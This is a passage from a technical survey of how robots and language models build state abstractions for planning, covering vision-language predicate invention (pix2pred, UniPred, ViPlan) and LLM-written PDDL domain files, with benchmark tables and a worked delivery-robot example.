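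A search like this can only keep distinctions that affected the results in the practice episodes, and there were few episodes. For most task types, each candidate program ran once on each of 12 to 32 practice instances. If the agent succeeds on all 12 instances with the full record, a program is allowed one failure but not two, so luck can decide which program is kept. The summaries also worked in ALFWorld rooms that the search had never used, but those rooms came from the same simulator. A delivery robot whose summary came from practice in a dry month would still have no reason to record whether the floor was wet.

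The search result may also be specific to the agent used in the search. When Chittepu and colleagues gave the ALFWorld programs, unchanged, to a different language model, Qwen-3.5, its success rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than with the full record, a difference within the range of chance. They still recommend running the search again whenever the agent changes, because a weaker agent may need to have facts written down that a stronger one can infer.

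## Proposing predicates for robot planning

A robot that has to clear a table, wipe it and put the wiper away must know which objects are relevant and work out the order of its actions. It can't wipe a table that still has toys on it, and if the wiper is at the bottom of a bin, it has to tip the bin out first. Planners handle such problems with *predicates*, statements about objects that are true or false in a given state, such as "the robot is holding the wiper" or "nothing is on the table". A set of predicates is a state abstraction because it treats all detailed states in which the same statements are true as one. Engineers usually write predicates by hand, but since 2024 several groups have used vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to propose them.

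### Planning at two levels

The detailed state of such a robot consists of continuous quantities, such as the position of every object and the angle of every joint, and searching all possible motions is infeasible for a task of twenty steps. Two-level planning instead uses an upper-level planner to search for a sequence of named actions, using only the predicates. At the lower level, a program picks the numbers each action needs, such as where to grip a block and where to set it down, and checks that the step makes the expected statements true.

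The upper level needs an *action rule* for every action. The rule lists the action's preconditions, which must be true before it, and its effects, the statements that it makes true ($E^+$) or false ($E^-$). If $s$ is the set of statements that are true now, and it includes all the preconditions, the next abstract state is

$$s'=(s\setminus E^-)\cup E^+.$$

Picking up a block adds "the robot is holding the block" and removes "the hand is empty". A classical planner, a program that searches over action rules, can try thousands of these updates per second.

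Predicates leave out most of the geometry, so a plan that satisfies every rule can still be physically impossible. The planner in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2022) therefore samples numerical parameters for each step of an abstract plan, goes back a step when it finds none that work, and moves on to the next abstract plan when it has exhausted the current one. In a simulated workshop with screwdrivers, hammers and wrenches, where the predicates could not express some physical constraints, this procedure solved 96.8% of the test tasks, compared with 42.8% when the planner could try only its first abstract plan.

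Their block-stacking task shows what happens when predicates are missing. The robot must put block 2 on block 3 and block 1 on block 2, and it starts with only the predicates needed to state such goals, "on" and "on the table". With these, the rules let the robot stack blocks it has not picked up, so the plan has two steps and fails at the first. With a "holding" predicate added, the plan includes picking blocks up, but it reaches for block 2 while block 4 is on it. A "nothing on top" predicate corrects this, but the next plan has the robot hold two blocks at once. The plan works only after the system adds a "hand empty" predicate. Over all the block-stacking test tasks, planning succeeded 3.2% of the time with the goal predicates alone, 98.4% with the predicates the system added, and 98.6% with a set the researchers designed by hand.

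### Proposing candidates and judging whether they are true

Silver and colleagues' system proposed predicates without a language model, by listing the 200 simplest formulas that a small grammar allows, such as "this measurement is below this threshold", along with negations and "for all" statements. This works when the robot has exact measurements of everything that matters, but a camera image doesn't include a measurement of whether a burger is cooked.

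*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to propose candidate predicates. The method, pix2pred, assumes the robot already has a library of skills such as picking, placing and wiping. It learns from 3 to 12 demonstrations. Each demonstration contains images taken before and after every skill, along with the skill's name and the objects involved. The method also starts with a few predicates, including those that state the goals.

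For each demonstration, the vision-language model lists statements whose truth changes with each action, then any others that might matter. It is also prompted for synonyms and antonyms, so from images of a burger patty on a grill it proposes that the patty is "cooked", then adds "grilled", "prepared", "raw" and "uncooked". A program deletes statements about objects that are not in the scene and replaces the remaining names with variables, so that "cooked(patty1)" becomes a predicate that applies to any patty. In most domains this gave more than 100 distinct predicates.

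The next step is *grounding*, or deciding from raw observations whether a predicate is true. Pix2pred gives the vision-language model the current image and a list of statements, and the model answers true, false or unknown for each. The program treats unknown as false. After the first image, the model also gets the previous image, its own previous answers and the name of the skill that the robot or the demonstrator has just used. During training, the model then rechecks its answers.

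The main alternative is to write predicates as code. A program can decide whether one block is on another by comparing their recorded positions, without any image. In *InterPreT* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a person corrects the robot in ordinary language, and a language model turns the corrections into predicates written as code. TheoryCoder-2, which a later section covers with other systems that write simulators, also has Python functions as predicates. Code gives the same answer every time, but it can only use what the robot has already measured. InterPreT also needs much more from the person because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, it relies on detailed descriptions in words to go with the demonstrations. Where the simulator supplied measurements, pix2pred added candidates from Silver and colleagues' grammar to its visual ones.

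### Selecting the predicates that make planning work

When Athalye and colleagues kept the whole pool of a hundred overlapping and partly mislabelled predicates, the method failed completely because the action rules overfitted to coincidences in the few demonstrations. Pix2pred therefore starts with no selected predicates and repeatedly adds the candidate that most improves a score, stopping when the improvement falls below a threshold.

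The score comes from Silver and colleagues. They wanted the predicates that make two-level planning fastest, but measuring this directly would mean training several neural networks for every candidate set. They estimate it from the demonstrations instead. For a set of predicates $\Psi$ and demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$,

$$J(\Psi)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,t_i+(1-p_n)\,t_{\max}\Big],\qquad p_i=(1-p_{i-1})\,(1-\epsilon)\,\epsilon^{\,|\ell_i-\ell_d|},\quad p_0=0.$$

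Here $\ell_i$ is the number of actions in the $i$-th abstract plan the planner finds for the task, and $\ell_d$ is the number in the demonstration. The quantity $p_i$ estimates the chance that planning ends with the $i$-th plan, and $t_i$ estimates the work done by then as the number of abstract states created plus 1,000 for the attempt to find motions. The penalty for finding nothing, $t_{\max}$, is 100,000, and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001. Lower scores are better.

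Suppose that a demonstration has six actions and that the planner considers only its first plan. If the predicates lead to a two-action plan, $p_1$ is about $10^{-20}$ and the score is almost exactly 100,000. If they lead to a six-action plan after the planner creates 30 abstract states, the score is about 1,031. A five-action plan scores 99,999, so getting close to the demonstration's length barely improves the score. Silver and colleagues' experiments suggested that considering more plans per task smooths the score and makes the search easier.

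The score is based on the assumption that a good demonstrator would have used a shorter plan if one had worked, so an abstract plan shorter than the demonstration is probably impossible. The score uses only the demonstration's length, not its actions, so it takes little compute, but it depends on the demonstrations being close to optimal. If a person takes a needless step, the score penalises predicates that allow the shorter plan, even though that plan works.

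Silver and colleagues also tried choosing predicates by how well the action rules predict the next abstract state, which is close to the model-irrelevance condition described earlier. This did much worse because it chose good predicates but too few of them. In block stacking, "holding" and the goal predicates were enough to predict every recorded step. A planner also needs to know which actions are impossible, such as lifting a covered block or holding two blocks at once, but the successful demonstrations contain no such attempts, so this criterion does not penalise rules that permit them.

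Pix2pred learns its action rules during the same search. It groups recorded steps in which the same skill had the same effects and makes one rule per group. In the simulated tests, a statement became a precondition if it was true before at least 80% of the steps in the group, which allows for some wrong labels. The method also threw away rules that covered less than 5% of the uses of a skill, because these usually came from labelling errors.

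The resulting models are small and partly readable. For one version of the burger task, pix2pred kept two invented predicates, "cooked" and "empty hands". For a kitchen task, it kept none of the visual candidates, only a formula that is true when a burner's recorded z value is above 1.59. Turning the knob makes the formula true, but a reader would be unlikely to guess from the rules that this threshold matters.

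Some of the rules pix2pred learns are false. One burger rule lets the robot put a top bun on a patty only if the patty is cooked. The patty was always cooked first in the demonstrations, so "cooked" became a precondition. This did no harm in the tests, where the goal was a cooked burger, but it would stop a robot from planning to rest a bun briefly on a raw patty. Trying this once would have shown that the rule is false, but pix2pred doesn't try actions to test its rules.

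In Liang, Kumar and colleagues' *VisualPredicator* (2024) and similar methods, the robot explores by using its skills and learns by comparing its successes with its failures, according to Athalye and colleagues. These methods therefore need a robot that can act and an environment that someone can reset after each failure. Pix2pred can learn from pictures of a person's hands, and Athalye and colleagues suggest using it to write a first model that the exploring methods then correct.

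### How well pix2pred planned

Athalye and colleagues tested pix2pred on five simulated sets of tasks and on two tasks with Spot, a four-legged robot. The simulated tasks were boiling a kettle, pouring coffee and three kinds of burger making. They had new goals, and they involved more objects and longer plans than the training tasks. Some burger tasks required up to 30 skills in a row. The main comparison was with ViLa, in which a vision-language model looks at images and chooses the actions itself. Pix2pred outperformed the earlier methods on four of the five simulated sets.

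Pix2pred and ViLa did about equally well in the kitchen, where plans have only two steps, as long as ViLa had the demonstrations in its prompt. ViLa's success dropped sharply on the burger tasks with 15 or more steps. In about half of the burger tests, the robot began with something already in its hand, which never happened in training, and ViLa had it reach for the next object without putting the first one down. Pix2pred had a predicate for an empty hand, so its planner had the robot put the object down first.

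On Spot, the researchers ran each method on five variations of each task from three starting positions. They counted a run as a success if the method produced a correct plan, so the figures don't measure whether the robot could carry it out.

| Task | Training demonstrations | Correct plans, pix2pred | Correct plans, ViLa with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and wipe a table | 6 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
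| Operate a juicer | 10 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Most of the difference came from goals that required the robot to combine parts of several demonstrations. On three such goals, ViLa failed all nine runs, while pix2pred succeeded in six of nine. Fifteen runs per task are too few for fine comparisons, but the burger results point the same way.

The vision-language model was poor at choosing which of its own proposed predicates to keep. In a variant where it selected them directly, it chose useful ones such as "cooked" and "chopped" but also redundant or inconsistently labelled ones such as "raw", "available" and "whole", and the resulting rules generalised worse on all the tests. The search avoids this problem by using the model's labels as data. If the model labels "cooked" reliably and "prepared" erratically, the rules built on "cooked" are simpler and predict better plans, so the search selects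 "cooked" even though the model does not strongly favour either word.

### Why proposing and selecting are separate jobs

Useless proposals slow the search. Suppose the pool holds 200 candidates, the search keeps three, and each evaluation takes 5 seconds. The search evaluates 200 candidates in the first round, 199 in the second, 198 in the third, and 197 in the final round, which finds no improvement. That is 794 evaluations, or about 66 minutes. With 1,000 candidates, it would take about five and a half hours. In the Spot tasks, the vision-language model sometimes proposed more than 1,000 statements, so Athalye and colleagues had to limit it to 25 per demonstration.

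If "hand empty" is not in the pool, no search over the pool will find it. Athalye and colleagues say that the method fails if the pool lacks a predicate that the tasks need. This is why the prompt asks for synonyms and for statements of only slight relevance, and why the limit of 25 is risky. Because the search adds predicates one at a time, it can also overlook two that are useful only together.

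Selection can also discard a sensible predicate that a vision-language model proposed from general knowledge. For the delivery robot, the model may propose "the floor is wet", but if the demonstrations come from a dry month, the predicate won't improve any plan and the search will drop it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, measured several of these effects. Their system, UniPred, has GPT-4o propose predicates along with a guess at which actions make each one true or false. For every proposal it then trains a small neural network to judge the predicate. Nobody labels any images. If the guess is that picking something up makes "hand empty" false and placing it makes it true, the network must answer "true" before every pick and "false" after it, do the reverse for every place, and keep its answer the same across all other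 actions. For one recorded step, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{JS}\big(\hat v\odot m^0\,\big\|\,\hat v'\odot m^0\big)+\frac{1}{|S^1|}\sum_{p\in S^1}\mathrm{BCE}\Big([\hat v_p,\hat v'_p],\big[\tfrac{1-t_p}{2},\tfrac{1+t_p}{2}\big]\Big).$$

The vectors $\hat v$ and $\hat v'$ contain the network's outputs before and after the action, with a value between 0 and 1 for each combination of objects. The mask $m^0$ selects the outputs that the action should not affect, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) penalises any change in them. $S^1$ contains the outputs that should change. For these, $t_p$ is 1 if the action makes the statement true and −1 if it makes the statement false, so the target values before and after the action are (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalises deviations from them. If the guess about the effects is wrong, no network can satisfy all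 the constraints and the loss stays high. UniPred converts the loss to a score from 0 to 100 and gives GPT-4o this score before the next round of proposals.

*Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) introduced this way of training in a system called IVNTR, which doesn't use a language model. The paper contrasts IVNTR with methods that need a ready-made list of candidate predicates from a grammar or a language model. IVNTR instead searches through the possible patterns of effects. Each action can make a predicate true, make it false or leave it unchanged, so ten actions allow $3^{10}$, or 59,049, patterns for a single predicate.

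In Wang and colleagues' comparison of UniPred with IVNTR, UniPred's language model mainly saved learning time. On three simulated domains, the two systems had similar success on new tasks, but IVNTR took 3.2 to 4.2 times as long to learn.

| Simulated domain | UniPred, success on new tasks | UniPred, learning time | IVNTR, success on new tasks | IVNTR, learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites that collect readings | 95% | 20 minutes | 94% | 85 minutes |
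| Block towers | 82% | 68 minutes | 73% | 216 minutes |
| Matching tools to screws, nails and bolts | 100% | 196 minutes | 100% | 753 minutes |

UniPred solved far fewer tasks when it stopped proposing predicates before the pool was complete, and it learned more slowly when it started without an initial set of proposals. Averaged over four simulated domains, the full system succeeded on 94.2% of new tasks after 87 minutes of learning. When GPT-4o could propose only once, learning took 48 minutes and success fell to 25.0%. When the system skipped the initial proposals but kept the later rounds, learning took 228 minutes and success was 90.0%. Another variant told GPT-4o only whether each proposal had passed, without its numerical score. Success was practically unchanged and learning took 16% longer.

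UniPred also removes a limitation in how earlier systems selected predicates. The rule for wiping a table has the precondition "no toy is on the table", but no action always makes this true, since picking up a toy does so only if it was the last one. The earlier search required fixed effects, so it could not build a sound model around such a predicate. UniPred's action rules change only basic statements such as "toy 1 is on the table", and the planner derives the "no toy" statement from them after each step. When IVNTR was given the same mechanism, it planned from real photographs about as well as UniPred did. Without it, IVNTR failed on every simulated table-cleaning task.

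### How often a vision-language model judges a predicate correctly

All of Spot's planning failures in Athalye and colleagues' tests, and most of the failures in simulation, happened because the vision-language model misjudged a predicate during a test. The learned rules were fine. UniPred's researchers then separated errors of proposal from errors of judgment. They ran pix2pred on photographs from two of their own tasks and supplied part of the answer. These are the success rates for producing a workable plan on five held-out tasks in each domain, with repeated runs:

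| Method | Clear and wipe a table | Retrieve objects from clutter |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92% | 98% |
| IVNTR with UniPred's selection step | 90% | 96% |
| Pix2pred, given the correct predicates and some correct labels | 73% | 87% |
| Pix2pred, given the correct predicates | 33% | 18% |
| A vision-language model planning directly, with hand-written constraints | 11% | 30% |

Without help, pix2pred did not propose "hand empty" and could not learn a usable model. Given the correct predicates, it still failed on most tasks. Correcting some of its judgments recovered much of the lost performance, so wrong judgments were also a large problem in these scenes.

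The comparison calls for some caution because it comes from the designers of a rival system, and because UniPred's networks trained on about 20 demonstrations of the same kinds of scene, whereas pix2pred's judge had no training on them. In their own tests with Spot, Athalye and colleagues had supplied "hand empty" and "holding" in advance because Spot's cameras can't see its gripper, so their success with six demonstrations is compatible with the later failure to propose "hand empty". Wang and colleagues similarly report that Silver and colleagues' grammar solved none of Wang's block tasks, although it had solved 98% of Silver's, which were set up differently.

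*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested how well vision-language models judge whether predicates hold, without having them propose any. It supplied correct predicates and action rules, and the models answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" A classical planner used the answers to make a plan. After each action, the program queried the model about the expected effects. If they had not happened, it queried the model about the whole scene again and replanned. For comparison, the same models planned directly from the images.

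Whether the models did better as judges or planners depended on the scene. The five best open models of the 21 that Merler and colleagues screened solved 46% of the block-stacking tasks as judges and 9% as planners. In a simulated household, they solved 5% as judges and 34% as planners. Block scenes are tidy and fully visible, and the stronger models were nearly perfect on "on", "left of" and "right of". In the household, even the strongest model was right less than 90% of the time on "next to", "open" and "reachable", and a single episode could require up to 120 judgments.

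Small error rates add up quickly over many judgments. If each judgment is correct with probability $a$ and errors are independent, all $n$ are correct with probability $a^n$. At 95% accuracy, ten judgments are all correct about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10}\approx 0.599$.

| Accuracy per judgment | 10 judgments all right | 30 all right | 120 all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | practically never |
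| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 89% |

Using few predicates helps, but the number of judgments also grows with the number of objects. Six blocks have 30 ordered pairs, so "on" alone requires 30 answers. Average accuracy can overstate how well a model makes these judgments. At most five of the 30 statements can be true at once, so a model that always answered "no" would be right at least 83% of the time but would never detect a block on top of another.

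Assuming that errors are independent underestimates how many images have no errors, because a model that misreads a dim image will get several statements wrong together. Some errors also concern statements that the plan doesn't use, and a robot can recover from others by checking and replanning. But the robot relies on the same model for those checks. Merler and colleagues found that when the model wrongly judged a precondition false, the planner could end up in a state from which it had no plan. When the model wrongly judged a precondition true, the robot repeatedly attempted the same impossible action. Reminding the model of its earlier mistake made little difference.

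The household result also depends on information that doesn't come from the images. One model, planning directly, solved 24% of the household tasks whether it saw the real images or blank ones. Text descriptions of objects out of view and general knowledge of how households work were enough to reach that rate. On the blocks tasks, blank images reduced its success from 16% to 4%. A vision-language model that proposes predicates can draw on the same general knowledge, which may be why proposing works better than judging. The model can propose "the drawer is open" just by knowing that drawers open, but it has to look at a particular drawer to judge whether the statement is true.

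In ViPlan, asking the model to reason before answering gave no consistent benefit. Athalye and colleagues, however, had found that accurate labels depended on the model first describing what had changed between two images. Their prompt included the previous image and answers, and ViPlan's did not, so comparing images may matter more than reasoning.

In ViPlan, GPT-5.2 did little better than GPT-4.1, and both showed the same split between the blocks and household domains. Newer models may do better, but even one that gets 99% of its judgments right would get all 120 in an episode right less than a third of the time.

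One way to reduce these errors is to train the judge on the scene, as UniPred does. Its remaining failures on a real robot arm were still mostly misjudged predicates, in situations unlike those in training. Another way is to change the scene. Spot's vision-language model could not determine whether a cup was under the correct valve of the juicer, whatever the predicate was called. Athalye and colleagues solved this by drawing two labelled regions on the table, so that the model only had to determine whether the cup was inside one of them.

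## Writing action rules for a classical planner

The robots in the previous section learned their action rules from demonstrations. A language model can also write the rules directly from a plain-language description, using a notation that classical planners read. This requires no demonstrations and produces a short text file that a person can check line by line. But the planner treats the file as a complete account of the world, so it can return a plan that looks good even when the file contains a false rule.

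### The short route in PDDL

The usual notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which McDermott and colleagues introduced in 1998. It splits a task into two files. The domain file declares the predicates and contains one rule for each action. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. Here is a domain file for the delivery robot, with the long route divided into two steps:

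```
(define (domain delivery)
  (:predicates (at-depot) (at-lobby) (carrying ?p) (delivered ?p))

  (:action take-short-route
    :parameters (?p)
    :precondition (and (at-depot) (carrying ?p))
    :effect (and (delivered ?p) (not (carrying ?p)) (not (at-depot))))

  (:action go-to-lobby
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (at-depot)
    :effect (and (at-lobby) (not (at-depot))))

  (:action deliver-from-lobby
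    :parameters (?p)
    :precondition (and (at-lobby) (carrying ?p))
    :effect (and (delivered ?p) (not (carrying ?p)) (not (at-lobby)))))
```

A name that starts with a question mark is a variable, which the planner replaces with an object such as a parcel. An effect with "not" makes a statement false. The problem file for a wet day could be this:

```
(define (problem wet-tuesday)
  (:domain delivery)
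  (:objects parcel1)
  (:init (at-depot) (carrying parcel1))
  (:goal (delivered parcel1)))
```

A planner that looks for the shortest plan returns one step, which is to take the short route with parcel 1. Now somebody declares one more predicate, `(corridor-dry)`, and changes one line of the short-route rule:

```
    :precondition (and (at-depot) (carrying ?p) (corridor-dry))
```

The simplest version of PDDL has no negative preconditions, so the rule requires a corridor that is dry rather than one that is not wet. Any statement that the problem file does not list counts as false at the start. The file for the wet Tuesday does not list the corridor as dry, so the planner treats it as not dry. The planner now returns two steps, going to the lobby and delivering from there.

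Both plans are formally valid. A plan is valid for a pair of files if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds at the end. The program VAL can confirm this by stepping through the plan. VAL checks the plan only against the rules, not the real corridor, so it accepts the one-step plan for the first file even though the robot breaks the parcel when it follows that plan. I will call the first file unguarded and the second guarded. The unguarded file contains the false rule that led the robot to earn 4 a day instead of 9.1 in the first section.

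The guarded file only helps if the problem file is also correct. If nobody adds `(corridor-dry)` to the initial facts on dry days, the robot takes the long route every day.

### How much the person writes

In LLM+P, a 2023 system by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, a person writes the domain file, which contains the action rules. As Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues describe it in *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (2024), the language model receives the domain file, a new task in ordinary words and one worked example, and it writes the problem file. A planner solves the problem, and the language model puts the plan into ordinary words. The quality of the rules depends on the person who wrote them, and the language model can be wrong only about the starting facts and goal of the current task. Oswald and colleagues object that an expert must still write the domain file and the example.

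How well a language model does this smaller job depends on how much of the problem file it writes. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026), models translated only the goals, which video game testers had written in informal language. Every model was right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 older models on writing whole problem files, without examples, for 13,203 tasks. The best model, LLaMA-3.1-405B, matched the reference file in about 32% of all tasks and in only 11% of those with more than 50 actions. A whole problem file can contain dozens of initial facts, and one missing fact can change the task.

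In 2023, Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues had the language model write the domain file as well, and a person corrected the file before a planner used it. Much of the later work, including that of Oswald's group, has followed this design, although later systems have mostly tried to replace the person with programs.

### From a description to a domain file

Guan and colleagues' system writes the rule for one action at a time. According to Oswald and colleagues, each prompt has five parts: an instruction, one or two worked examples from a block-stacking domain, a description of the whole domain, a description of the action, and a list of the predicates written so far. The model writes the rule and adds any new predicates it needs to the list, which goes into the prompt for the next action. The system works this way partly because models in 2023 could read only a limited amount of text at once,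 and partly because a user can more easily correct a single action.

A shared list of predicates lets a planner chain the rules together. Suppose the rule for picking up a parcel makes `(carrying ?p)` true, but the model later writes a delivery rule that requires `(loaded ?p)`. Each rule makes sense by itself, but picking up a parcel doesn't make it possible to deliver it. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026) therefore instruct the model to reuse existing predicates and create a new one only when necessary.

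A parser then checks the syntax. If it rejects the rule, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times per action in the 2026 system. Many of the errors are trivial, but one wrong character is enough for the parser to reject a rule. Vyas and colleagues found that the LLaMA models wrote ":preconditions" where PDDL has ":precondition", and that several other models left out the colon before "action".

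After the syntax check, programs can test whether the rules fit together. Every predicate must have the right number of arguments of the right types, and a planner must be able to solve at least one problem. When the planner finds no plan, *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth et al., 2026) gives its language model a summary of the planner's report. The summary includes how many facts the plan could reach and how many actions the planner discarded because their preconditions could never be met. In the parcel example, the planner would discard the delivery rule because no action makes `(loaded parcel1)` true.

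The unguarded file passes all of these tests. Its syntax is correct, its predicates are consistent with each other, and a planner solves the wet-day problem with it in one step. Finding the error requires feedback about the content of the rules, and researchers have tried several kinds.

In Guan and colleagues' system, a person who knows PDDL reads the file and notes mistakes and corrections. Someone who knows the building might notice the missing precondition immediately. But this requires an expert, and Oswald and colleagues point out that such judgments are subjective and can't be automated.

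Another kind of feedback takes less work and uses plans that are already known to work. Oswald's group run each known plan through the new domain with VAL and give the model a message if an action can't be applied or the goal isn't reached. This check finds rules that are too strict. For example, if the model has written that the robot may go to the lobby only when the corridor is dry, the known long-route plan fails on the wet day. The check does not find the unguarded rule, because removing a precondition never makes a working plan fail, so the long-route plan is valid in both files.

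Landmarks fill this gap. A landmark here is a set of actions, at least one of which must appear in every valid plan. For example, every valid delivery plan on a wet day includes going to the lobby. A program finds plans in the new domain and reports any landmark they miss, so the one-step plan down the wet corridor would fail this check. In the 2026 experiments, landmark messages were about as effective as messages from known plans. But both the landmarks and the known plans in these experiments came from a correct domain, which someone building a new domain doesn't have. A person could still write a few known plans from experience.

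PDDLCoder checks each plan with a second prompt to a language model, so it doesn't need a correct domain for comparison. The second prompt contains the original description and the plan but not the PDDL files, so that the model judges what the plan would do rather than how the rules look. In a test task about sorting coloured rings onto pegs, models often write rules that let the robot take a ring from underneath another. The description never forbids this, but the language model can often detect the problem from the plan. PDDLCoder produced working plans for 95 of 106 test problems with this check and 73 without it. On the ring problems, removing the check reduced success from 93% to 40%.

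This check might miss the unguarded file if the description doesn't mention wet floors. The model would then have to think of them itself, and the same model left them out when it wrote the rules.

### Comparing the plans of two domains

To measure how often generated domains are correct, researchers need a correct domain to compare them with and a way to make the comparison. Oswald and colleagues tried comparing the text by counting the predicates that appear in only one version of an action, and concluded that this is a poor measure. Two rules can differ in several predicates and allow exactly the same behaviour. A difference of one predicate can also change the behaviour, as it does with the guarded and unguarded short-route rules, only one of which breaks parcels.

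Their alternative is to try the plans of each domain in the other. Take a problem, and let $\Pi$ be the problem with the correct domain and $\Pi'$ the same problem with the generated one. A planner finds a set of plans $P$ for $\Pi$ and a set $P'$ for $\Pi'$. VAL then checks every plan in $P$ against $\Pi'$ and every plan in $P'$ against $\Pi$. In the 2024 version, the two domains count as equivalent only if all the plans pass in both directions. The 2026 version gives a graded score called heuristic domain equivalence, or HDE. Let $f$ be the share of the plans in $P$ that are valid for $\Pi'$, and $b$ the share of the plans in $P'$ that are valid for $\Pi$. The score is their average:

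$$\mathrm{HDE}=\frac{f+b}{2}.$$

The share $f$ falls when the generated rules are too strict, and $b$ falls when they are too permissive. If the planner finds no plan with the generated domain, $b$ counts as 0.

On the wet Tuesday, the guarded domain has one plan, the long route, and the unguarded domain has two, the short route and the long route. The long route passes in the unguarded domain, so $f$ is 1. Only one of the unguarded domain's two plans passes in the guarded domain, so $b$ is 1/2 and the score is 0.75. On a dry day both domains have the same two plans, so the score is 1. The unguarded domain therefore averages 0.875 on a test set with one wet problem and one dry problem.

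A set of rules that is wrong only for wet days scores 1 if all the test problems are dry. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for equivalence, as Oswald and colleagues acknowledge. They used two simple problems per domain in 2024, with up to 100 of the shortest plans for each, and five problems per domain in 2026. More varied problems make a false rule less likely to go undetected, but this error is caught only if the test problems include a wet day.

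### Error rates in 2024 and 2025

In the 2024 experiment, seven open models rewrote 32 actions from nine domains. The prompt listed the allowed predicates with explanations and described the action in a sentence, without its preconditions or effects. The researchers then put the generated actions, one at a time, into an otherwise correct domain. The table shows the results for four of the models, as percentages of all outputs.

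| Outcome | LLaMA-2 7B | StarCoder | LLaMA-2 70B chat | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 16.3% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 0.3% |
| Wrong types, arguments or names | 20.6% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Planner finds no plan | 47.3% | 51.4% | 39.2% | 43.6% |
| Planner finds plans, but the domains differ | 10.6% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 25.6% |
| Equivalent on the test problems | 5.2% | 12.3% | 21.3% | 24.8% |

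The largest model wrote valid PDDL 94% of the time and an equivalent domain 25% of the time. Its most common failure was a domain for which the planner finds no plan, which is relatively harmless because the user knows that something is wrong. The dangerous cases are in the fourth row, where the planner returns a plan based on false rules. The 70B model produced these about as often as equivalent domains, so when the planner found a plan, the domain was correct only about half of the time.

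These models are long obsolete, and the task was easier because every other action in the domain was already correct. Vyas and colleagues repeated the test with 20 newer models and five wordings of each instruction. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large 2 did best. For every model, about as many actions fitted the domain as parsed, but noticeably fewer were equivalent.

Vyas and colleagues also found that the generated actions were very similar to the reference actions, and concluded that language models could produce near-accurate drafts for an expert to finish. This seems right if the expert knows what to look for. But nothing in the text shows that a precondition is missing, and a draft that is 95% correct may take as long to check as one that is 80% correct, because the expert has to think through every action.

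Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to many more domains in *TEXT2WORLD*. They collected 1,801 PDDL files from public sources, removed duplicates and poor files, and had people write descriptions for 103 of them. They used 101 to test 16 models. Each description lists the predicates and actions but leaves the model to infer preconditions and effects. The researchers measured the share of domains that a validator accepted, then scored how well the preconditions and effects matched the reference using F1. F1 combines the share of the model's entries that are right with the share of the right entries that the model found.

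| Model | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted after three corrections | Preconditions, F1 after corrections | Effects, F1 after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 89.1% | 65.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 75.2% | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| o3-mini | 54.5% | 84.2% | 50.4 | 53.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 64.4% | 44.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.6% | 56.4% | 39.2 | 37.7 |

The F1 columns appear to count a domain that the validator rejects as zero, so they combine invalid PDDL with errors in valid files. If so, DeepSeek-R1's average precondition score on accepted domains was about 73 (65.0 / 0.891), and GPT-4o's was about 75. The two models differ mainly in how often they write valid PDDL. In valid files, each omits or gets wrong roughly a quarter of the preconditions.

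Text similarity was again a poor predictor of whether the validator would accept a domain. The validator accepted none of LLaMA-3.1-70B's domains, yet their text was 84% similar to the references, about the same as DeepSeek-R1's. After the model was trained further on 601 synthetic domains, the validator accepted 49% of its domains at the first attempt and 70% after corrections. The original failures were mostly in notation. Similarly, two worked examples in the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate after corrections from 64% to 88%.

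Hu and colleagues then read through the domains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written with the two examples. Of the 101, 24 were correct, 12 still had syntax errors and 65 had errors of content. They sorted the content errors, 91 in all, into four groups:

| Kind of error | Share of the 91 errors |
|---|---|
| Incomplete: preconditions or effects missing or wrong | 58% |
| Redundant: unnecessary preconditions or effects | 18% |
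| Contrary to the description | 14% |
| Different wording with the same meaning | 10% |

The last group shouldn't count as errors. In most of the rest, as with the unguarded file, the model leaves out a condition or effect that the description did not state explicitly. Redundant preconditions are less common and cause a different problem, making the planner miss plans that would work.

Some of these errors happen because the descriptions leave much to infer. When Hu and colleagues wrote the preconditions and effects into the descriptions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's precondition score after corrections rose from 44 to 65, and GPT-4o's from 56 to 65. The translations were still imperfect even with nothing left to infer. In 2024, Oswald and colleagues found that naming a few of the preconditions made no clear difference for the LLaMA models and improved StarCoder's results by about ten points.

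### What newer models have changed

The 2026 system from Oswald's group writes whole domains rather than single actions. It uses eight domains, some well known and some that the researchers invented so that no model could have seen them. Each model wrote each domain 20 times under each kind of feedback, for a total of 160 runs per model for each kind.

| Model | Average HDE, no feedback | Average HDE, best feedback | Perfect scores, no feedback | Perfect scores, best feedback |
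|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 72% | 17 of 160 | 35 of 160 |
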